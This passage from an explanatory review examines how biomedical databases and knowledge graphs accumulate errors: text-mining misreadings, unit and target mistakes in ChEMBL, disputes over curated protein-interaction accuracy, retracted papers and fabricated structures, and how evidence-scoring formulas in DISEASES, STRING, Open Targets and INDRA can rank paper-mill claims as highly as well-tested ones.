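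Bachman and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of incorrect assertions in such collections come from errors in machine reading, and that few come from problems in the underlying science. They did not test this claim, because they checked only whether each sentence supported the statement, not whether the finding was true. Reading errors do seem far more common than fabricated findings, even if the classifier that flagged 15% of recent cancer papers was right about all of them. However, honest findings that fail when repeated could also account for many incorrect assertions. The failures in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology came from a small set of prominent papers, so they don't give a rate for the whole literature, but they make "overwhelming majority" hard to accept.

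The text-mined statements were still useful. The researchers used data from experiments that switched off genes one at a time in more than 700 cancer cell lines, and looked for pairs of genes whose loss had similar effects. They then checked how many of the strongest similarities could be explained by a known relation between the two genes. Relations from curated databases explained 11%, and adding the text-mined relations raised this to 22%. A user who discarded all text-mined statements to avoid the errors would also lose these additional explanations.

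### What newer software changes

These figures are for an older generation of reading programs, which relied heavily on grammatical rules and lists of names. The team collected some of the output as early as 2019. Newer systems, such as the one that supplies Open Targets, use neural networks that take in the words around a name, which are needed to tell one "ER" from another.

If a sentence denies a link between a gene and a disease, the Open Targets system will still record an association, however accurately it recognizes their names. STRING's language model is better suited to such cases because it classifies whether a sentence reports a relation.

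Late in 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI approach that would make BindingDB's human curators unnecessary. They added that US patents are so well structured that AI would contribute little to preparing them. Current models may do much better, but relations that older software extracted stay in the databases and knowledge graphs until someone processes the papers again.

### Wrong units

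People read papers more accurately than the programs in the INDRA study did, but they sometimes face the same ambiguities. *Activity, assay and target data curation and quality in the ChEMBL database* (Papadatos, Gaulton and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of "H4", which can mean a line of rat liver cancer cells or one of human brain tumour cells. If a paper uses only the short name, even an expert may be unable to tell which cells the researchers used.

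Mistakes with units are more common. The IC50, a common measure of a drug's potency, is the concentration that halves the activity of the drug's target, so a lower number means a stronger drug. Papers report it in more than a hundred units. ChEMBL's curators enter what the paper reports, and software converts the result to a standard unit, usually nanomolar. If a curator enters 50 nanomolar as 50 micromolar, a strong drug appears a thousand times weaker than it is. ChEMBL also lists potencies on a logarithmic scale, which makes them easier to compare and to use in models. On that scale, this error lowers the drug's value from 7.3 to 4.3.

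A single wrong entry can distort the average of several correct measurements. Papadatos and colleagues note that people who train models often begin by averaging all the values for a compound and its target. If two papers reported 50 nanomolar and a curator entered one as 50 micromolar, the average would be about 25,000 nanomolar.

ChEMBL's software flags a possible transcription error when two papers report the same kind of measurement for the same compound and protein, but the values differ by a factor of exactly 1,000 or 1,000,000. In the early 2015 release, which contained more than 13 million measurements, it flagged 382. This is a minimum, because the method only works when a second paper cites or repeats the value, and most compounds probably have no such paper.

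Another check flagged 187,108 records in the same release for implausibly high or low values. Some of those values are probably correct. The check also misses many unit errors, since it accepts any IC50 between 0.01 nanomolar and 100 micromolar. For example, a drug's IC50 of 50 nanomolar would pass if it were recorded as 50 micromolar.

Some unit errors were already in the papers. Medicinal chemists often compare their new compounds with known drugs in a table, using values from older papers. In one case, a later paper from the same senior researchers repeated several of their earlier values with the wrong units, and ChEMBL's curators copied the values from both papers as printed. Even a correctly repeated value can mislead, because it looks like a second, independent measurement. The software flagged 64,860 possible duplicates of this kind.

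ChEMBL flags doubtful records but keeps them, so the people who train models have to decide whether to use them. It leaves the logarithmic value blank for records with a validity warning, so anyone who trains only on logarithmic values avoids those records. Databases that import ChEMBL's data may not carry over all the distinctions it makes.

### Wrong targets and misdrawn molecules

Identifying the target is easy when researchers test a compound on a single purified protein, but Papadatos and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of ChEMBL's measurements come from such tests. Most of the rest come from tests on cells, tissues or whole animals, where the compound could be acting on several proteins.

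Researchers have long tested drugs on strips of guinea pig intestine to see whether the drugs affect muscarinic receptors, which make the muscle contract. Scientists now think that one receptor, M3, causes most of the contraction, but many of the tests predate this finding, and the tissue contains even more of a related receptor, M2. ChEMBL once linked such a test to every member of the receptor family, with a flag to show that the link was uncertain. Anyone who ignored the flag would have concluded that the drug had been tested on each receptor separately. ChEMBL now links the test to the family as a whole. If the sequence of the tested protein is unknown, the database may also substitute the equivalent protein from another species, again with a flag.

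The curators recorded as much as the experiment could show, so these entries are not exactly mistakes. They become errors when someone building a training set treats every link between a drug and a protein as a direct measurement.

Tiikkainen, Bellis and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating error rates in bioactivity databases*, estimated how often curators make mistakes by comparing ChEMBL with the databases Liceptor and WOMBAT, whose curators had read the same documents. According to Papadatos and colleagues, the team looked for measurements on which two of the databases agreed and the third differed, which suggests that the third was wrong. The databases disagreed most often about the structure of the molecule, followed by the target, the value and the type of measurement. The ChEMBL team corrected its errors in later releases. This comparison can't detect errors in the documents themselves,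 because all three databases would have copied them.

BindingDB's ranking is different, with unit mistakes ahead of wrong targets. But BindingDB relies partly on complaints from users, who are much more likely to notice a drug that seems a thousand times too weak than a molecule with one atom out of place. The two databases also cover different documents, since BindingDB concentrates on patents.

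Liu and colleagues believe that curation errors in BindingDB are uncommon, noting that users report fewer than ten a year. This is weak evidence, because most users download the data in bulk and have no reason to open the original documents. For several years, BindingDB also invited authors to check the entries from their own papers, but almost nobody replied and it stopped asking. BindingDB has two people check each patent, which is a better reason for confidence.

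Specialists who look closely at a small set of compounds do find database errors. Škuta, Southan and Bartůněk (2021), in *Will the chemical probes please stand up?*, merged lists of chemical probes, compounds that researchers use to block one particular protein and see what happens. The merged collection contained 4,466 probes, and manual checks found errors in about 40 entries. The most common error was listing a test on purified protein as a test on cells, or the reverse. In other entries, a wrong unit or target gave a false picture of what else the compound acts on, which matters because researchers choose a probe for acting on one protein and little else.

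Škuta and colleagues found 40 errors in 4,466 entries, just under 1%, but they don't report how many entries they checked by hand, so the true error rate is unknown. They corrected the errors in their own collection and notified the original databases to keep the errors from spreading further.

Authors could prevent many of these mistakes by sending their data directly to the database. Mendez and colleagues favour this partly because chemists could supply each structure as a computer file, so no curator would have to redraw it. Databases would also gain negative results that never reach a journal.

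### The dispute over curated protein interactions

The sharpest disagreement about curators' accuracy concerns proteins that bind each other. For *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets*, Cusick, Yu and colleagues (2009) reread the papers behind several samples of database entries.

They began with 100 pairs of yeast proteins, drawn at random from those with only one supporting paper. In 35 cases, they concluded that the paper did not report the interaction. In another 40, the paper reported it but did not confirm it by a second method. Only 25 passed both tests. One of the errors resembles the software's trouble with TPP1. Researchers had found that the protein Swc3 attaches to another protein, but two yeast genes share the name SWC3, and the database listed the wrong one.

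The human results were worse. The team rejected 72 (45%) of 160 interactions supported by a single paper, most often because the entry had the wrong species or protein. Cusick and colleagues attributed the errors to the papers rather than to careless curators, because papers often omit the species and use old names that are hard to trace.

Members of IMEx, a consortium of interaction databases, replied later in 2009 in a paper by Salwinski and colleagues. According to the summary in *Curating the innate immunity interactome*, they put their own error rates at 2–9%. Cusick had also criticised the databases for having surprisingly few interactions in common, and they explained that this was intentional, because they divide up the papers to avoid duplicating work. *Curating the innate immunity interactome* also suggests that the criticism of the databases rested largely on subjective measures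 such as this low overlap. That is unfair to Cusick and colleagues, who got their error rates by rereading the papers.

The contrast is even starker with an earlier check by the curators of BioGRID, the database that supplied Cusick's yeast sample. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Reguly and colleagues (2006) re-examined 4,111 of the database's yeast interactions one by one and found errors in about 4%.

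Much of the gap in the human data probably comes from different definitions of an error. A curator's job is to record what the paper reports. Cusick and colleagues checked whether the paper showed that two human proteins bind each other directly. They rejected an interaction if one of the proteins came from a mouse, even if the experiment was sound. Some databases had deliberately recorded such results as human interactions, assuming that equivalent proteins behave alike in related species. Cusick and colleagues also rejected pairs found together only in a larger cluster of proteins, since the two might not touch. Either kind of entry could follow the database's rules and still count as an error in their study.

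The yeast figure is harder to explain this way, because the 35% were interactions that the re-readers could not find in the paper. The choice of sample may explain some of the gap between 4% and 35%, but probably not all of it. BioGRID's curators checked interactions among 1,203 proteins from a network that other researchers had already filtered. Cusick's team took only interactions with one supporting paper, and a third of those came from papers that each reported at least 100 interactions, where a given pair may be a single line in a long table.

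Neither side was neutral. The databases were checking their own work, and several members of Cusick's team had produced large maps of protein interactions by testing thousands of pairs in the laboratory. Their article argues that such maps can be more reliable than curated data.

The right figure depends on the question. Someone checking whether an entry matches its paper should expect an error rate nearer to the databases' 2–9%. A model meant to learn which human proteins touch each other needs data that meets Cusick's stricter standard, and many more of the entries failed that standard. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data* used the higher figure to estimate how many interactions occur in yeast, assuming that 35% of the curated interactions with only one source were false. It acknowledged that 35% might be too high, which would make its estimate of the total too low.

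All these checks are old, and the databases have changed since. Since 2012, several of the largest have agreed on common rules for curation. *The Intricacy of the Viral-Human Protein Interaction Networks* reports that IMEx databases now check each entry twice before releasing it, and that software looks for inconsistencies. Stricter checking helps less with interactions that curators never entered. Reguly and colleagues found that their dataset had missed 5–20% of the interactions in papers it shared with other databases, and that the others had missed 36–50%. A model that treats unrecorded pairs as proteins that don't interact will learn from these omissions too.

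Cusick's team rejected a much smaller share of the interactions that had more than one supporting paper. Of 188 human pairs that databases had linked to at least two papers each, the team rejected 16 (8.5%). But when they counted each paper separately, 38% of the entries were wrong, because they kept a pair if at least one paper supported it. After the re-check, 40% of the pairs had fewer than two valid papers, and most of those had just one. Most of these interactions were probably real, but the databases had overstated the evidence for them.

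## Retracted and fraudulent papers found in databases

Auditors can find retracted papers in a database without rereading them, by checking the papers it cites against a list of retractions. Few databases have published the results of such a check. In the checks that exist, the share of retracted references ranges from 0.16% in Reactome to 1.3% in two microRNA databases. The share of unreliable papers is certainly higher, because journals retract only a small fraction of the papers that deserve it.

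### The Reactome and microRNA audits

Reactome's staff wrote scripts that check every paper the database cites against PubMed's retraction labels and the Retraction Watch database. Ragueneau and colleagues reported in November 2025 that journals had retracted 62 of 39,806 references. The staff judged 51 of the 62 unusable. They removed 18 of the 90 affected reactions, revised 66 and left 6 unchanged. They also revised 108 of 129 written descriptions of reactions and pathways.

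Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, examined two databases in a field with many retractions. miRTarBase lists the genes that each microRNA acts on, and the Human MicroRNA Disease Database (HMDD) links microRNAs to diseases. Both treated data from retracted papers exactly like data from other papers.

| Database | Date | Papers cited | Retracted | Share |
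|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactome | Reported November 2025 | 39,806 | 62 | 0.16% |
| miRTarBase | October 2021 | 8,660 | 116 | 1.34% |
| HMDD | October 2021 | 19,281 | 251 | 1.30% |

The microRNA databases had more than eight times Reactome's rate. Checking them all on the same date would probably have shown a wider gap, because the lists of retracted papers grew a great deal after 2021. *Continued use of retracted papers* found 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed in August 2020. González-Márquez and colleagues found 13,569 there in April 2023.

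Both microRNA databases released new versions around the time of the audit or later. According to *Machine learning in the development of targeting microRNAs in human disease*, miRTarBase 9.0, released in 2021, drew on 13,389 studies, far more than Zhu and colleagues counted. HMDD's September 2022 version drew on 19,280 papers, one fewer than they had counted a year earlier. Its curators had therefore probably not removed the 251 retracted papers, unless they added almost the same number of new ones. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of retracted papers for either database. Retracted papers in HMDD matter for prediction because researchers widely use it as a benchmark to train and test models that link microRNAs to diseases.

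### Reactome's explanation for its low rate

Ragueneau and colleagues call the impact on Reactome "remarkably low" and suggest that two editorial policies may explain it. Curators cite only a minimum set of authoritative papers on each process, and outside reviewers check the result. Where possible, curators also rely on at least two independent expert views for each reaction.

Despite careful selection, Reactome doesn't appear to have a lower rate of retracted papers than the literature it draws on. *The IUPHAR/BPS Guide to PHARMACOLOGY in 2026*, which describes a curated database of drug targets, puts the number of retraction tags in PubMed and its European counterpart at about 28,500. The European index holds nearly 46 million records, so the overall rate is about 0.06%. At that rate, Reactome's 39,806 references would include about 25 retracted papers, but they include 62.

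This comparison is rough because Reactome also searched Retraction Watch, which lists more retractions than PubMed, and because the 46 million records include many old papers that nobody is likely to re-examine. A fair test would compare the papers Reactome cites with papers on the same reactions that its curators did not select. But nothing in the available figures suggests that selection lowered the rate.

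The subject of the papers better explains the gap between the databases. Zhu and colleagues report that microRNA papers made up 48% of the genetics retractions in Retraction Watch in 2020 and 68% in 2022. The microRNA databases' rate of 1.3% may be no worse than their field's, since the region that includes microRNAs on the map by González-Márquez and colleagues had a retraction rate of 4.2%. Reactome covers human physiology in general and probably cites few microRNA papers.

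The policy of using two expert views may limit the damage from a retracted paper, though it can't keep the paper out of the database. Of the 90 affected reactions, 72 stayed in Reactome, which suggests that most had other support. But most of those 72 needed revision, which could mean anything from replacing a reference to redrawing a step.

### What other databases have reported

Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of ChEMBL, UniProt, DisGeNET or the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database. In an undated blog post, the ChEMBL team called the problem "very minor", citing the small number of retractions that PubMed listed for the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, but gave no count of affected ChEMBL entries. A low number is plausible for chemistry, though it could also mean that few people have looked for fraud there. The team was still deciding how to handle retractions when it wrote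 the post.

Some databases check their references for retracted papers but don't publish how many they find. The Guide to Pharmacology adds warning tags to retracted references, and Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary and database for describing what genes do, automatically leaves out annotations based on retracted papers.

*Retracted articles in Wikidata* (chem-bla-ics, 2025) found that 499 statements in Wikidata, a general database that anyone can edit, cited retracted articles in February 2025. The blogger calls this a small number, and also found that two of his own papers cite retracted articles.

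Software that builds databases can extract claims even from text that marks a paper as retracted. SemMedDB contains statements that a program extracted from PubMed, and people have built knowledge graphs from it. *Predatory Medicine* (2022) searched it for the word "Retracted:", which journals often put in front of a retracted paper's title, and found 538 sentences and 398 extracted statements. SemMedDB held some of the retracted articles under two PubMed numbers, one for the original paper and one for the retraction notice. Since a notice often repeats the paper's title, a retraction can make a claim look as if two papers support it.

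### Why the true numbers are higher

Most unreliable papers never appear on a retraction list. Park and colleagues found that journals had retracted hardly any of the papers with wrong DNA or RNA sequences, many of which were in gene knowledge bases. Authors who recheck their references can find unreliable papers that a retraction list would miss. In a *Correction* to their 2018 review of an RNA involved in bowel cancer, Neve and colleagues removed 32 of 353 references as dubious. Journals had retracted some of the papers on this RNA, while others contained suspicious figures or appeared to come from paper mills.

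Retractions also take time. The microRNA papers that Zhu and colleagues studied were retracted a median of 22 months after publication, and a quarter took more than three years. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) cites an average of nearly 33 months for retractions in general. A database that adds new papers promptly will therefore include some that journals have yet to retract.

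An auditor may miss a retracted paper because the list they use omits it. Zhu and colleagues found 887 retracted microRNA papers by combining several sources, but Retraction Watch had labelled only 86% of them as retracted. PubMed's labels are less complete than Retraction Watch's. In September 2023, González-Márquez and colleagues found 18,786 papers in Retraction Watch that PubMed also indexed. Five months earlier, PubMed itself had marked 13,569 papers as retracted.

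Matching a database's papers to retraction records can also fail. Researchers usually match papers by an identifier such as the DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to articles. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) excluded Retraction Watch records that had no DOI, which reduced the number of records from 49,721 to 39,449. An audit that relied on DOIs alone could not match the excluded records, about a fifth of the total.

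Any audit soon goes out of date because the list of retracted papers keeps growing. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* counted 50,457 retractions in the Retraction Watch database in August 2024. By February 2026, the database listed more than 63,000 retracted articles (TUHH University Library, 2026).

A count of retracted papers can also overstate the number with false findings. Journals retract some papers for plagiarism or because the publisher made a mistake, and their data may be sound. Bakker and colleagues cite studies in which problems with data or methods accounted for between 22% and 54% of retractions. Reactome's staff considered 11 of the 62 retracted papers in their database still usable. But this overcount is probably small compared with the number of unreliable papers that journals never retract.

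### How retractions get lost

A curator can read a retracted paper without knowing that it is retracted. Bakker and colleagues mention a study of emergency medicine in which only 39% of retracted papers had a watermark identifying them as retracted. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* reports that most retracted Covid-19 articles remained available somewhere as unmarked originals. Even when there is a retraction notice, it may be too vague or euphemistic for the curator to tell whether the data were wrong.

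Journals sometimes publish no notice even after an official investigation finds misconduct. In June 2021, a Chinese government committee published its findings on seven papers that Zhu and colleagues describe. Journals eventually retracted four. Zhu and colleagues found no journal notice for the other three, although the committee had called for their retraction over fabricated or falsified data or the use of a paper mill. A database that checks its references against retraction lists would keep all three.

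People who are told about a retraction may not act on it. Bakker and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers alerted review authors that their systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies, cited retracted clinical trials. A year later, 89% of the reviews had not been corrected.

Fixed database releases add another delay. ChEMBL puts out two or three releases a year, according to its *General Questions*. If a journal retracts a paper just after a release, users will have the affected data for months even if the curators act at once. As with PrimeKG, downloaded copies keep the data for longer. Other tools also distribute dated copies, such as the files on CyTargetLinker's *CTD* page, which were made from the June 2025 release of the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database.

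In its blog post, ChEMBL calls wrong data that spreads without provenance "the most insidious case", especially in resources that merge many sources. Deleting an entry at the source doesn't correct such copies. *The Confidence Information Ontology* (Bastian, Chibucos and colleagues, 2015) points out that when databases delete entries after a retraction, users may never learn that the entry existed and was wrong. Someone with an old copy may notice a row missing from the new release, but can't tell whether the finding was false or the database merely reorganised its files. The paper proposes keeping the entry and labelling it "rejected".

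Later papers can also spread a retracted claim. Zhu and colleagues examined 478 citations that a sample of microRNA papers received after retraction, and only 19 of the citing articles (4%) mentioned the retraction. About 30% of the citations were in reviews, which often restate a finding in a single clear sentence from which text-mining software can extract the claim. If the database then deletes everything it took from the retracted paper, the copy from the review will remain, because it is listed under the review's own identifier and the review has not been retracted.

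### SIRT5 at UniProt

*Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how UniProt's curators dealt with a false claim that came from honest research. The claim concerned SIRT5, one of seven human enzymes called sirtuins. Three of the seven are good at removing acetyl groups, which are small chemical tags, from other proteins. The other four, including SIRT5, have similar sequences, so they were annotated with the same function.

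Experiments seemed to confirm this for SIRT5. One group reported that it removed acetyl groups in the test tube. Another found that in mice it activates CPS1, an enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. The second group concluded that SIRT5 activates CPS1 by removing its acetyl groups, although they had not shown that the removal caused the activation.

In late 2011, two independent studies showed that SIRT5 removes different tags, malonyl and succinyl groups. In mice without SIRT5, acetyl levels did not change, while succinyl levels rose sharply. SIRT5 does activate CPS1, as observed earlier, but the original explanation was wrong.

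UniProt's curators kept the old claim and added warnings. In the entry for human SIRT5, they still mentioned the removal of acetyl groups but noted that it might not happen in living cells. They also included a caution in the entry for mouse CPS1. In the Gene Ontology annotations, they attached the qualifier NOT to the link between SIRT5 and the removal of acetyl groups.

Checking a retraction list would not have led to these changes, because the correction came from new experiments. The curators had to read several papers together and decide which was right. Meanwhile, other researchers kept publishing the old claim. One such paper relied on an antibody that, as the paper acknowledged, also reacted with some of the other tags. The curators first left this paper out, then decided to include it to warn users about the weakness.

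Warnings like this only work if they stay with the data. If somebody builds a knowledge graph from the Gene Ontology annotations and keeps the gene and function columns but ignores the qualifier, the curators' correction will enter the graph as another copy of the error that SIRT5 removes acetyl groups.

UniProt also spreads information automatically from well-studied proteins to similar ones. After the correction, it used a rule based on the new SIRT5 findings to describe more than 3,000 proteins that curators had not reviewed individually. Mistakes can also spread widely. Poux and colleagues mention another UniProt error, based on a misinterpreted paper, that lasted 20 years and reached other databases.

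### Fabricated structures in the Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is an archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit structures directly and usually publish a paper about them, so the archive isn't strictly a literature-mined database. But its curators must also decide what to do with an entry when the paper about it turns out to be fraudulent.

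In 2006, a team that included H.M. Krishna Murthy of the University of Alabama at Birmingham published a structure of C3b, an immune system protein, in *Nature* (archive code 2HR0). Another crystallographer, who had his own structure for comparison, noticed large gaps where the molecules in the crystal should have been in contact. That December, he and three colleagues questioned the structure in a short communication to *Nature*. Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for fraud* (2016) reports that the university investigated, found no raw data or other records to show that anyone had determined the structure by experiment, and held Murthy solely responsible.

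In December 2009, the university announced that it planned to retract 12 structures and 10 papers. According to the wwPDB, the group of organisations that runs the archive, an employer's request was not enough to remove a structure. The authors or the journal had to retract the paper, or the US Office of Research Integrity had to make a formal finding of misconduct. In February 2015, eight of the 12 structures were still in the archive.

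A later statement by the wwPDB gives the dates of removal:

| Date of removal | Structures removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 1 | Journal retracted the paper |
| February 2010 | 3 | Journals retracted the papers |
| January 2016 | 1 (2HR0) | *Nature* retracted the paper |
| May 2018 | 7 | US Office of Research Integrity requested removal |

The last seven structures stayed in the archive for more than eight years after the university's announcement because the archive's rules made its managers wait for a journal or a government agency. The managers knew about the finding from the start, so incomplete retraction lists did not cause the delay. The wwPDB says the policy gives depositors due process and protects the archive's integrity. That is a reasonable concern when the person accused denies wrongdoing, and Murthy did not support the *Nature* retraction. But during those years,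 people who analysed the archive in bulk could include fabricated structures without knowing it.

The crystallographers Weichenberger, Pozharski and Rupp criticise the policy in *Twilight reloaded* (2017), arguing that depositors should not be able to block the removal of a bad structure. They give examples of structures that contain a short protein fragment unsupported by the experimental data. Two of these, deposited years earlier, had no published paper for a journal to retract. They warn that wrong entries lead to wrong results when researchers mine the archive, and cite a disputed analysis of the sites where proteins bind zinc.

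The problem persists. *Duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank*, which cites work from 2025, found many structures that researchers had deposited more than once, including some that seem to be copies of another structure with a different small molecule added. It reports that the archive can withdraw such entries only if the depositors agree, and recommends that the archive at least mark duplicates with a warning. The entry for 2HR0 now has a notice that it is obsolete because of the retraction, but users can still download the files from the *Obsolete* page on PDBj, the archive's Japanese site.

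## How databases score evidence, and how false claims gain high scores

When a database has several papers on the same relation, it usually combines them into one evidence score, so that users can rank relations or leave out the weakest. DISEASES, STRING, Open Targets and INDRA use quite different formulas, but in all of them more supporting papers raise the score, and a paper that contradicts the claim doesn't lower it. Counting papers works if they are independent. But if several come from the same source, such as a paper mill, a false claim can score as highly as a well-tested one.

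### Counting papers that mention a gene and a disease

For each gene and disease, DISEASES gives points to every paper that mentions both. Grissa and colleagues took the current formula from *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles* (Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues, 2018). A paper earns 1 point if the two names appear anywhere in it, another 2 if they share a paragraph, and another 0.2 if they share a sentence. A paper can therefore earn at most 3.2 points for a pair, however often it repeats the two names.

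Adding up the points from all papers gives a count, C(G, D), for gene G and disease D. The score is:

S(G, D) = C(G, D)^0.6 × [C(G, D) × C(all) / (C(G) × C(D))]^0.4

Here C(G) is the gene's total with all diseases, C(D) is the disease's total with all genes, and C(all) is the total for all pairs. The first factor measures how much people have written about the pair. The second compares this with the amount expected by chance, given how much they write about the gene and the disease separately. In *DISEASES*, Pletscher-Frankild, Pallejà and colleagues (2015) applied an earlier version of the formula to abstracts and pointed out that it lowers the score of a gene that papers often mention with other diseases.

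C(G, D) appears in both factors and the exponents add up to 1, so doubling a pair's points doubles its score if the other totals hardly change. Doubling the gene's overall total while the pair's points stay the same lowers the score by about a quarter.

The software then converts the score to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the pair's score is above the background of chance co-mentions. Users see half the z-score as a number of stars. Text-mined links can get at most four stars and links from curators get five, because the database's creators consider text mining less reliable than curation. If one of the curated databases that DISEASES imports had accepted the fabricated paper about gene X and stomach cancer, the false link would have the highest rating from that paper alone.

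Any paper that mentions the pair earns points, even if it only repeats somebody else's result. This has mattered more since DISEASES began to include full articles, because introductions usually summarise other researchers' findings. If 20 legitimate papers mention the claim about gene X in their introductions, the database counts 21 papers in favour of the claim, including the original, and each can earn the full 3.2 points.

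Including full articles was still an improvement overall. The number of text-mined links with four stars rose from 1,044 in the first version of DISEASES to 18,129 in the second, and the text-mined scores also agreed better with curated links.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

STRING has seven types of evidence, which it calls channels. Three depend heavily on papers: text mining, experiments from interaction databases, and curated pathway databases. The other four compare genomes or patterns of gene activity, so a fabricated paper about a single gene would hardly affect them.

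Each channel gives a pair of proteins a score between 0 and 1. The current help page of STRING explains how the database combines them, starting from a probability of 0.041 that two randomly chosen proteins are associated. The calculation removes this starting probability from each channel's score c, combines the results, and adds it back once:

1. For each channel, a = (c − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041)
2. For all channels together, A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …
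3. Combined score = A + 0.041 × (1 − A)

STRING's older help page *How are the scores computed?* gives the example of a pair that scores 0.621 for experiments and 0.585 for text mining. After the first step, these become 0.605 and 0.567. The chance that both channels are wrong is then 0.395 × 0.433, or about 0.17, and the combined score comes to 0.836. Many researchers keep only pairs above 0.7, a threshold this pair would not have passed on either channel alone.

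Multiplying the two chances of error is correct only if the channels are independent, and STRING's scoring assumes that they largely are. But a BioGRID curator may enter an interaction from the same paper that STRING's text-mining software has processed. If the same few papers produced both scores in the example, the second score adds almost no evidence for the interaction, and the combined score should have stayed near 0.6. STRING's developers do try to correct for overlapping evidence within a channel.

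STRING's scores come closer than most databases' scores to estimating whether a relation is real. Its staff calibrate each evidence channel by checking how often protein pairs with a given score belong to the same known pathway or, for physical interactions, the same known complex. False papers should therefore lower all the scores slightly, but because the calibration is an average, it won't reflect that papers on microRNAs in bone cancer are much less reliable than papers on yeast. For small-scale experiments, the score depends on the method. Evidence from X-ray crystallography typically scores very high, and a fabricated crystal structure of two proteins would score as high as a real one. STRING also transfers evidence to the equivalent proteins in other species, at a reduced score, so a false interaction can spread beyond the organism in the paper.

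Open Targets limits the effect of repetition. According to Open Targets' *Target–disease associations*, the platform sorts the pieces of evidence from each source from strongest to weakest, then divides the first by 1², the second by 2², the third by 3² and so on. It adds up the results and divides the total by 1.644, roughly the highest sum possible:

Source score = (e₁/1² + e₂/2² + e₃/3² + …) / 1.644

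The platform combines evidence scores using what it calls a harmonic sum. For example, scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 give (1 + 0.225 + 0.089) / 1.644, or about 0.80. With text mining, all mentions of a gene and a disease in one paper count as one piece of evidence. If each paper had the maximum score of 1, one paper would give a source score of 0.61, three would give 0.83 and ten would give 0.94, so the first paper would add nearly twice as much as the next nine combined.

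The platform then multiplies each source's score by a weight and combines the results with the same formula. Most sources have a weight of 1, but text mining has only 0.2, so a link supported by text mining alone can't get an overall score above about 0.12, even with thousands of papers. A single curated entry from Reactome is enough for 0.37, because every such entry has an evidence score of 1, according to Open Targets' *Target–disease evidence*. A false claim that gets past a curator therefore does much more damage than a paper mill could do by flooding the text-mining source.

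However, no evidence can lower the sum. Even if ClinGen, a panel-based review of disease genes, has refuted a link, its verdict adds a little to the score, because the platform gives refuted links 0.01 instead of zero. A phase III drug trial that stopped early because of negative results counts as 0.35 in favour of the link, which is half the usual 0.7 but more than the 0.2 for a phase II trial that is going well. Open Targets warns users that its scores help to rank targets but do not express confidence that a link is real, a warning that is not included in the scores used to train a model.

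### INDRA's estimate of whether software read the text correctly

INDRA gives each statement it collects from the reading programs a "belief" score. Bachman and colleagues calculate this score with a formula that separates a program's systematic errors, which recur at every mention, from its random errors, which may not recur in the next sentence.

Let s be the systematic error rate, r the random error rate and n the number of mentions. A statement is wrong with probability s because of a systematic error. If there is no systematic error, which has probability 1 − s, the statement is wrong only if the program has misread all n mentions, which has probability r^n. The belief is what remains:

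Belief = 1 − [s + (1 − s) × r^n] = (1 − s)(1 − r^n)

The table shows the result for a program with a systematic error rate of 0.05 and a random error rate of 0.3, and the result if the program made only random errors.

| Mentions | Belief with s = 0.05 and r = 0.3 | Belief with s = 0 and r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | More than 99.9% |

The systematic error rate caps the score at 95%, and three mentions bring it close to that limit. Bachman and colleagues tested versions with and without systematic errors on statements they had checked by hand. The version with only random errors fitted much worse, because even statements with many mentions were sometimes wrong.

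A user can estimate both error rates by checking a few statements. For example, Reach's accuracy of 48% for statements with one mention and 83% for those with ten implies a systematic error rate of about 0.17 and a random one of about 0.42. The formula then predicts 68% accuracy for statements with two mentions, and the team found 63%. The formula is less accurate on individual mentions. It predicts that many statements will have a mixture of correct and misread mentions, but in the checked sample a statement's mentions tended to be either all correct or all wrong, so errors repeat even more than the formula predicts.

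When several programs have extracted a statement, INDRA multiplies their chances of being wrong. Two programs with the rates in the table and ten mentions each would give a score of 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. This again assumes that errors are independent, so the score is too high if the programs share mistakes.

All these percentages estimate whether the program read the papers correctly, not whether the experiments were sound. Suppose that ten papers from a paper mill report that protein A binds protein B, and a program extracts the statement from all ten. The belief will be 95%, which is a fair estimate of the chance that at least one of the papers really contains the statement, but not of the chance that the proteins bind. Bachman and colleagues treat unreliable studies as a separate problem, though users can easily miss the distinction when they download a file with a column called "belief".

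The two questions also require counting evidence differently. If three programs extract the same relation from one sentence, their agreement is useful evidence that the sentence contains it, but not further evidence that the experiment worked, because there was still only one experiment.

### Three independent papers and three from one mill

Grissa and colleagues raise this problem. As far as they know, every test of text mining has measured only whether the software correctly extracts what the text states. They suggest that counting co-mentions deals with false findings indirectly, because a high-scoring link will appear in several publications. They also removed known paper-mill articles from their corpus. Several publications are good evidence only if they are independent, as a short calculation shows.

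Suppose that one in ten claims of the form "gene X promotes stomach cancer" is true. Before any tests, the odds that such a claim is true are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a laboratory is five times as likely to publish a supporting paper when the claim is true as when it is false. For example, tests might support a true claim half the time and a false one a tenth of the time. Each independent supporting paper then multiplies the odds by 5. After three such papers, the odds are 5 × 5 × 5 to 9, or 125 to 9, a probability of 125/134, or about 93%.

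If all three papers come from a paper mill that would support any claim, the mill is equally likely to write them whether or not gene X has anything to do with stomach cancer. Each paper therefore multiplies the odds by 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability at 10%, even with thirty such papers. A database that counts papers gives both claims the same score.

Honest papers can also depend on each other. If three papers from one laboratory all used the same contaminated cells, they count as only one test, and the odds are 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

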